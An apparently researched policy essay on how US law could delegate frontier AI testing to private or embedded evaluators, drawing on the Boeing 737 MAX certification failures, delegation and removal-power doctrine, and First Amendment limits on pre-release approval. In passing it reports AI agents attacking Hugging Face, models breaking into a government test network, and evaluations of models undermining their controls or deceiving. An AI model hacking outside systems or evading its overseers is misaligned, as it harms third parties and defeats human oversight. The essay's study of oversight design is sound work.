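A law telling an agency to test AI models for hacking or weapons-building abilities would easily survive a challenge for excessive delegation. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes on that ground, both in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's note on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A much vaguer law would probably survive too, but judges might read it narrowly. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that the justices now deal with excessive delegation partly through the major questions doctrine.

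The same case covered delegation to private parties. The FCC relies on a private non-profit company to forecast the fund's costs, and the challengers said that this company was in effect setting the charge. The Court compared the arrangement with two older coal laws. It had struck down the first, in 1936, because it let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. It had upheld the second, in 1940, which let boards of coal companies propose prices, because a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court found the FCC's arrangement permissible for the same reason as the 1940 law. The company "may not make policy", and its forecasts have no effect until the FCC adopts them.

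A private laboratory could therefore test an AI model and recommend that the government hold or clear it. A law would be harder to defend if the laboratory's certificate by itself allowed the release. It is less clear whether a law could let the certificate take effect unless the agency objected within 30 days. The FCC's rules contained a similar clause, under which its charge counted as approved after 14 days, but the Court accepted it because the FCC had already reviewed the forecasts and set the charge. That reasoning would not cover an agency that never reviewed the certificate.

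These limits are modest. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures, and the Court replied that the agency's consent is enough "regardless of how freely given". A delegation can therefore be lawful even if the agency hardly ever disagrees with the private party, as was roughly the case with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

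Before airlines can fly a new airliner, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which published safety rules apply, and then on certification plans for how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule. Engineers carry out the tests and calculations. Someone must then make a formal finding that the evidence satisfies each rule, and the FAA issues the certificate once all the findings are complete. A new version of an existing aircraft gets an amended certificate, and mostly the changed parts need fresh review. Each individual aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

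Since the middle of the twentieth century, Congress has let aviation regulators delegate findings to private engineers, most of whom work for the manufacturers. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually. Under a system it created in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, the manufacturer instead runs a unit of its own employees, which the FAA supervises. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50 staff.

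### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the 737 MAX in 2012. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

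The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing had described MCAS as a small change to an existing system and said it would rarely activate, so the FAA's engineers did not examine it closely.

In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing made the MCAS software much more powerful. It could now activate at low speeds and move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing it. The agency's key certification engineers did not know about it. Neither did the officials who decided what training pilots needed, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, since it had promised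 Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the system that moves the tail, but it let the aircraft keep flying. That December the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

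### What the investigators found

In its September 2020 report, after an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected activation of the system in four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Members of the delegated unit knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the unit's members who answered said they perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request.

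In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the criminal charge. The deceit was part of the cause, and it might have misled the FAA even if the agency's own staff had made every finding. But the inspector general's account also shows a fault in the delegation itself. The FAA decided what to delegate based on Boeing's description of the risks, and it had no reliable way of learning that the description was out of date.

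Congress addressed this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems that can move an aircraft without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve each member of a delegated unit, and managers who pressure a member face penalties. The agency also may not delegate findings about critical design features until it reviews the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

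The act did not end delegation to Boeing. An expert group that it required reported in February 2024 that some of the company's employees still doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had failed to refit its bolts, a manufacturing fault unrelated to MCAS. Even so, the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years from June 2025. The agency had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX after the crashes, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks.

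### When other countries stopped trusting the FAA

Before the crashes, other countries mostly accepted an FAA certificate after limited checks of their own. China grounded the 737 MAX within a day of the second crash and the European Union followed a day later, while the FAA still maintained that the aircraft was safe. The United States grounded it on 13 March. European regulators then told the FAA that they would approve Boeing's repairs themselves rather than delegate to the Americans. They cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

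An American finding on an AI model would also be more useful if other governments could rely on it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), by a technology policy specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes that allied governments recognise each other's security evaluations so that companies don't have to repeat the same tests in every country. But the 737 MAX is a good argument against relying on one tester. European regulators had the staff to check the FAA's work, but did so only after 346 people had died. The White House temporarily removed the nearest AI equivalent of that second check in September 2026, when it asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

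### Why aviation still delegates

For almost 16 years before the collision over Washington in January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Manufacturers' own engineers had made many of the certification findings for those aircraft. Delegation is therefore compatible with an excellent safety record, though this doesn't prove that it made flying safe, since pilot training, maintenance and the investigation of every accident also contributed.

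Ending delegation would also be expensive. Two weeks after the FAA grounded the MAX, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA has an obvious interest in saying it needs delegation, but the basic point is hard to dispute. An airliner has millions of parts, and the people who understand a new system best are usually the ones who designed it. If the FAA hired enough engineers to make every finding itself, it would have to take many of them from Boeing.

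This argument is weaker for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and a few dozen good testers can examine the most dangerous abilities of each model. AISI does this with a little over 100 technical staff. Delegation is more attractive for work that requires long familiarity with a company, such as checking how it trains its models and monitors their internal use.

The FAA's delegates also apply published rules that engineers have refined over decades. An AI assessor who had to decide whether a model's safeguards were "adequate" would be choosing the standard as well as applying it. Choosing the standard is a policy decision, and the Supreme Court noted that the FCC's company could not make policy decisions. An agency should therefore write the standard before it lets anyone else apply it.

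If a developer keeps training a model after giving it to testers, the released model may be better at hacking than the one they tested, much as the final MCAS was stronger than the version in Boeing's early briefings. A statute could require developers to report every significant change made after a test begins, and could let testers rerun the parts of the test that the change affects.

### One director with two jobs

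The Federation of American Scientists objects to Executive Order 14409 because the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and applies it. Other agencies also do both jobs. The FAA, for example, writes aviation rules and applies them, but because those rules are public, a European engineer can check whether an aircraft meets them. The NSA's threshold is classified, which prevents this kind of outside check.

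The federation wants the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) to name some of its federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and cybersecurity staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do when private assessors check a cloud service that an agency wants to use. The arrangement would therefore easily meet the Supreme Court's conditions for using private help.

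It would add some time and cost, as the federation concedes. A bigger weakness is that the assessors would depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. Rasser recalls that the department's dispute with Anthropic arose after the company sought limits on the use of its models, and that a senior official called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar". A laboratory that depends on the department's contracts might hesitate to contradict it about an Anthropic model. Sponsorship by another department, such as Energy, would reduce this problem and keep the centres' expertise.

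### Verifiers that the developer hires

An agency could instead accredit private companies to test models and let each developer hire one of them. Several bills propose a version of this. It would bring in expertise that the government lacks, and competition between testers should keep the price down. But developers may prefer the tester that finds the fewest problems.

A field experiment in India shows how serious this can be and how to reduce it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 factories in Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal rules, the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat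 some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and their factories cut their pollution.

An AI agency could copy all of this by assigning verifiers at random, paying them from a common fund, and repeating some of their tests. But random assignment works less well with only a few qualified verifiers, because a developer would soon be assigned the same one again. Verifying AI also involves more judgement than measuring smoke, so it is harder to prove that a verifier was too lenient. The agency would need skilled testers of its own to repeat the tests, so hiring verifiers cannot fully replace building a capable public body.

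### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Embedded evaluators work at a developer's offices and can see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. The point is sound, although Apollo is an evaluator that wanted this kind of work.

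Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies privately sought considerable control over publication. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have the company's employees watch the evaluators work. The worry about secrets is reasonable, but a person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as secret can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

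Two days after that report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact some sensitive material.

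METR's report of 5 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), showed how much the right to redact matters. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

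METR was free to state its conclusion and to say how much was missing. That is a real protection, but readers still have to take the estimate largely on trust. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report and Anthropic refused, saying that publication could help other developers move faster. On 4 December the committee's chair asked again, this time for a confidential copy (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic's reason does not apply to a reader bound to secrecy. A statute could settle such disputes by giving a public tester the right to see everything the private one saw.

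OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), names four assessors: METR, Apollo, the interpretability company Goodfire and the non-profit laboratory Transluce. They may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, lasts six weeks and covers OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

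Altman had promised "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation. That could easily discourage an employee with bad news, the kind of person Congress tried to protect from pressure after the MAX. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

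Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily, but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. Apollo won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders can at least judge how much weight its findings deserve.

### Is METR independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

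METR's conduct is the best reply. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion", partly because the company had relied on a weak survey of its own staff. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It is funded from other sources, and by August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months.

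So METR can financially afford to displease Anthropic, but it would still lose its access. Gyges is right that this makes METR a poor substitute for a regulator. A bank cannot dismiss the government examiners who work in its offices, whereas Anthropic could end METR's visit at any time. For now, METR's main protection is the bad publicity Anthropic would get for doing so.

Not every evaluator can rely on donors as METR does, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there is no settled way to fund this work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to tell its clients that a leading model is unsafe. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not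 depend on it financially. Accenture will find it hard to stay financially independent of Anthropic with such a large joint project.

The table compares the possible testers.

| Tester | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Main threat to its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's own unit, as at Boeing | The manufacturer, with FAA approval of each member | The manufacturer | Pressure from managers |
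| Accredited private verifier | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Developers prefer lenient verifiers |
| METR at Anthropic | The developer | Donors | The developer can end its access |
| Federally funded research centre | A government department | The same department | The department's own disputes |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department | Congress | Political direction, and the need for developers' permission |

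### CAISI's staff and money

According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. AISI gets £66 million a year. In half a year, METR, a private non-profit, raised more than twice CAISI's total. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year, which Rasser compares to the price of one F-35 fighter. Even the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, calls CAISI "chronically underfunded".

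CAISI has done well to complete more than 40 evaluations with 30 staff, but that is too few people to both test new models and supervise a network of private verifiers. The FAA's experience suggests an agency can't safely delegate work it no longer understands. CAISI would probably end up relying on the verifiers' summaries, as FAA engineers relied on Boeing's descriptions of MCAS.

Congress could pay for more staff from general taxation or from fees on developers, as it partly does for drug reviews. Rasser prefers taxation, because an agency that lives on an industry's fees may come to treat the companies as customers. But CAISI's budget shows that annual votes in Congress can leave an agency underfunded for years. A compulsory levy on all large developers would partly avoid both problems, since no company could reduce its payment by complaining about a test result. In *Consumers' Research*,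 the Court upheld an industry levy with no fixed maximum, so Congress could probably charge developers whatever it takes to test their models, if it defined the testing programme clearly.

### Capture by industry

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Some critics expect this to happen to any AI agency that accredits private evaluators. Rasser answers that the existing system is worse. Before the June order against Anthropic, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent privately about the jailbreak. Amazon has invested in Anthropic but also develops rival models. Nobody outside the government knows whether an independent tester checked Amazon's claim before the Commerce Department acted.

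Rasser goes too far, however, in saying that a statutory agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than this. The FAA had a statute, published rules and thousands of employees, and its managers still sided with Boeing against their own engineers. Companies can keep lobbying a permanent agency, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Rasser's proposed protections are still sensible, including a waiting period before officials can join the industry, several competing evaluators, and public written findings.

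### Can Congress protect a tester from the president?

Rasser also proposes fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, because the Secretary of Commerce can now dismiss CAISI's director at will. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI would get a new director, Chris Fall. For most of the last century, Congress could have protected such leaders by letting the president dismiss them only for neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court largely removed that option on 29 June 2026, three weeks before Rasser's article appeared.

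In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six justices held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 decision that had protected the heads of many independent agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and that an agency uses this power when it carries out a law against private parties by making rules, deciding cases or suing, so whoever does these things must answer to the president. On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the central bank's distinct history, which an AI agency could not claim.

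A board that could block the release of a model would clearly be using executive power. Congress could still give its members fixed terms, but the president could dismiss them before those terms ended. The ruling may leave Congress more room to protect the members of a body that only tests models with developers' permission and reports what it finds, since that body would not be enforcing anything. This is uncertain because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. If that reading is right, the more power Congress gives a tester, the less it can protect that tester from the White House.

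One solution is for testers with no power over releases to make the technical findings, and for an official who answers to the president to decide what to do about them. The president could still dismiss the official, but could not so easily change the test result. The testers could be private, as in the federation's plan, since the president's power to dismiss officials does not extend to a contractor's employees. But the government could cancel the contract, so the law would have to fix its length and the grounds for ending it.

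The Congressional Research Service lists other options still available after the ruling, including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a requirement for more than a simple majority. Suppose a five-member board needs four votes to hold back a model, and the president's party has three of the seats. The president's allies could not hold back a rival's model without persuading a member from the other party. But a president who wanted every model released could dismiss two members, leaving too few to hold back any model. If the law instead required the board's approval for each release, the same two dismissals could block every new model.

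## Free speech limits on requiring approval

A law requiring approval for every release could be unconstitutional even if Congress writes it clearly. The First Amendment bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech". American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before expressing something, because of historical opposition to censors who controlled printing presses. Adam Thierer suggests in the Encode article that government oversight of model releases could violate the principle against prior restraint.

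The objection has four premises:

1. A model, or the text it produces, is protected expression.
2. Requiring approval before release restrains that expression in advance.
3. Courts presume that such restraints are invalid.
4. The government's interest in safety does not overcome the presumption.

### The case that AI is speech

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a model's answers, partly because Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a card to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues that the same principle bars the government from coming between a reader and a chatbot.

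The second argument compares AI developers to editors. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court described a social media platform's choices about what to show in its feed as protected expression. AI developers make similar choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to say. Barthold argues that if the 2025 order against "woke AI" applied to every model, not just those the government buys, a president could require chatbots to agree that the 2020 election was stolen.

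Barthold was writing mainly about laws that regulate answers, such as bans on companion chatbots for minors, but the Cato Institute applies the argument to the release of models. After the June order against Anthropic, Cato published an analysis arguing that "AI tools are speech" because they reflect their developers' views and give users many ways to express themselves. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, and that the risk of political retaliation is particularly high for a product that creates expressive content. Cato does not oppose all safety standards, but it wants them to be content-neutral and limited to a short list of catastrophic harms.

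### Source code, weights, answers and access

Source code has the best claim to protection. In the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three federal appeal judges held that the code was expression, because cryptographers use code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is persuasive but not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, another appeal court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do.

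This helps AI developers less than it seems to, because they rarely publish the source code of their best models, and an approval rule for models could still let them publish code and research papers.

Weights are harder to classify. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights, because engineers discuss algorithms with one another but do not discuss a model's trillions of numbers individually. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, likewise treats weights mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they say the *Bernstein* court refused to protect, but the judges expressed no opinion on object code because the case did not involve any.

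Barthold has a better argument for protecting weights, one that does not require them to be speech. At a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, Barthold noted that a state violates the First Amendment if it taxes a newspaper's ink and paper, although ink is not speech. Weights could be to a chatbot what ink is to a newspaper. But the tax that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983 singled out the press, whereas a test for hacking ability has nothing to do with publishing.

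A model's answers are more likely to qualify as protected speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them as the speech of the person using the model, though not of the model. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* objects that ChatGPT may call Paul the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so its answer is hardly a message from one human to another. This is a good reply to the argument about editors, but it doesn't answer the argument about readers, who can have a right to information even when there is no human speaker.

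The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's words are speech left the question open. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a suit against a chatbot company by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after conversations with its chatbot. The judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that those words were speech. The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* overstates this decision. FIRE, a free speech group, argued in a brief that the judge had broken with a tradition of protecting new media. The case later settled.

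With hosted access, the developer distributes neither code nor weights, so the free speech claim depends on the model's answers. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, partly because so much public discussion happens there. A user cut off from every chatbot could make a similar claim, but it would be much weaker for someone who has to wait a month for the newest model and can use the previous one in the meantime.

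### Does an approval rule restrain speech?

If a release contains protected expression, an approval rule restrains it in advance, even if the delay lasts only 30 days. The restraint is also broad, since a customer who wants help with a letter has to wait because the same model might write attack code for someone else. Castro points out that even the government's narrow review of books by former national security officials has led to years of disputes over delays. The Supreme Court upheld that review in 1980, but the official in that case had signed an agreement to submit his writing, while AI developers that reject CAISI's agreements have signed no such agreement.

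A law could avoid imposing a prior restraint if it required developers to submit models for testing but let them release the models without waiting for the results. The duty to submit would still carry some constitutional risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that compulsory disclosure may also violate the First Amendment, and they call California an early test case.

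### Function and message

The presumption against a restraint is strongest when officials judge what someone wants to say. If a law is content-based, meaning that it singles out particular topics or opinions, courts usually apply strict scrutiny and uphold it only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on noise in a park, has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

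Defenders of safety testing therefore argue that a review of dangerous abilities regulates conduct, not a message, and some good precedents support them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher also cite rulings that upheld restrictions on software for simulating nuclear reactions and for making untraceable guns.

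Barthold replies that a book is also a product, so the argument that a chatbot is a product would apply to books too. Talking is a chatbot's purpose, whereas displaying the time is incidental to a coffee maker's. Barthold accepts that the state may regulate a chatbot's cybersecurity, but is probably referring to the security of the service, not the model's ability to attack other people's systems.

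*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows where the line between conduct and message is hard to draw. The government argued that a ban on "material support" for terrorist groups regulated only conduct. The plaintiffs wanted to teach such groups to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court held that the ban did restrict the plaintiffs' speech, because it applied to them based on what they planned to communicate. The Court still upheld the ban.

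Testing whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen looks like regulating speech, because the danger lies in what the model tells someone. Mark and Scher accept that a court could apply strict scrutiny to such a test. A test of whether a model can break into a network by itself is much easier to defend as a test of conduct, because the attack works even if nobody reads the model's output. Attack code written for a user falls in between, but it is more like the DVD program than a lecture.

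### When safety can justify a restraint

An approval requirement is hardest for the government to defend if a court treats it like an order that stops a newspaper from publishing. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

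The government met that standard once, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, so the decision is weak precedent. The judge also had a particular article to assess, while officials reviewing a model have to predict what millions of users will ask it. The restraint became pointless once the information was available elsewhere, and a restraint on a model could soon become pointless too if a rival model has similar abilities.

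Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential. The government's evidence is better now, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and two models broke into AISI's hardest test network. Even so, a successful test would probably not show that releasing the model was certain to cause immediate harm.

The government might not have to prove that a model is about to cause harm. In *Holder* the Supreme Court did not require proof that either terrorist group in the case was about to attack Americans. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, although about 170 million Americans used it. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data did not depend on what anyone posted. Barthold thinks the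 ruling was a mistake, but it is a strong precedent for a review limited to hacking.

The four parts of a release therefore raise different problems.

| Part of the release | What an approval rule would stop | Presumption against the rule | Case for overcoming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Nothing, unless the rule also covers publishing code | Strong if officials object to its ideas | Usually weak, because code without weights gives an attacker little |
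| Weights | Downloads of the model | Weak if weights are only machine instructions | Strongest, because nobody can recall them |
| Hosted access | Use of the developer's service | Depends on users' right to receive answers | Weaker, because the developer can withdraw the model |
| Answers | All answers, harmless ones included | Very strong if officials judge opinions | Strong for working attack code, absent for opinions |

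### The Freedman safeguards

Some licensing of expression is lawful if the procedure is good enough. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved it, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set three conditions for film censorship:

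- **A short, fixed period.** Within a brief time set by law, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- **The burden on the censor.** The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- **A prompt judicial decision.** A judge, not the censor, must have the final say, and soon.

The Court reasoned that because a censor's job is to censor, he may care less about free expression than a judge does. The *Bernstein* judges applied the *Freedman* conditions to the encryption rules and found that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and that applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic came under a later version of the same export regulations. It had no end date and did not require the government to prove anything to a judge,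 so it would also have failed if those conditions applied.

The procedural safeguards for rules that require approval before speech do not always apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large park events even though the rule lacked some of them, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. The rule still needed clear standards and a way to challenge decisions in court.

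### A 30-day review for hacking, and one for political bias

Suppose Congress gives an agency 30 days to test whether a new model can take over a company network without help. On day 31 the developer may release the model unless the agency has gone to court. In court, the agency must prove that the model has this ability and that its safeguards are inadequate, and the judge has 14 days to rule.

This law would probably survive a free speech challenge. Its 30-day limit is close to the 28 days that Chicago's park officials could take to decide on a permit in *Thomas*, and well below the 50 to 57 days that the Supreme Court found too long for film censors in 1968. A month would be too long for a newspaper because news goes stale, but testers need time to run a model, and users can keep using older ones. The law also puts the burden of proof on the agency and requires a quick decision from a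 judge. If a court considers the test content-neutral, the law offers more protection than the Constitution requires.

If a law required the developer to prove that its safeguards worked, as a drug company must prove that its drug is safe, a court that applied *Freedman* in full could strike down that requirement. A secret threshold would be vulnerable even under the more lenient *Thomas* rule, because neither a developer nor a judge could tell whether officials had applied it fairly.

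Suppose officials also measure political bias and may hold back any model that leans too far in one direction. This part of the law would almost certainly fail, even with the same deadline, burden of proof and judge. The *Freedman* safeguards help officials stop material that the Constitution does not protect, such as obscene films. The Constitution does protect political opinions, so even a fair hearing could not give the agency a valid reason to suppress them. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court also rejected the idea that the government may correct the balance of opinions on a private platform.

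A court might strike down the bias test and keep the hacking test. But if the same officials had recorded a model's political score before blocking its release over hacking risks, the developer could argue that the security finding was a pretext. Congress would do better to assign the two tests to separate agencies. The government could probably still publish a bias score, as CAISI in effect did for DeepSeek, provided the score did not affect release.

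Mark and Scher note that safety training can change a model's political leanings even when nobody intends it. Courts usually tolerate a content-neutral law's incidental effects on speech, but a developer could cite such a change as evidence that a supposedly neutral test was shaping opinions.

### Questions that no court has decided

The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or a language model's output is speech. No court appears to have ruled on whether a model's weights are speech, whether delaying access to a hosted model violates users' rights, or whether a test for dangerous abilities is content-based. At the September panel, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what the First Amendment has to do with an AI agent that buys someone the wrong airline ticket.

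Two lawsuits could settle part of the free speech question, but both concern harmful output, so neither would directly decide whether the government may require approval before release. In one, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University, and argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In the other, xAI is challenging a Minnesota ban on technology that digitally undresses people, as Techdirt reported in July 2026.

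Courts can directly test whether an approval requirement violates free speech only if someone sues, and developers have little reason to do so. Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, therefore asks who outside the labs could bring such a case.

Congress does not need to settle whether model weights are speech before it acts. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights either way. This is sensible because a deadline and a quick hearing are a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole law.

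## Secrecy, reasons and appeal

A quick hearing helps a developer only if the developer knows why officials object to its model. The judge has to know too, and legislators and voters need some of the same information to decide whether the testers should keep their powers. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, who can ask questions, judge the answers and perhaps impose consequences. Under this definition, calling a government tester accountable means little without specifying to whom it is accountable.

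| Who is owed an explanation | What they need to know | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
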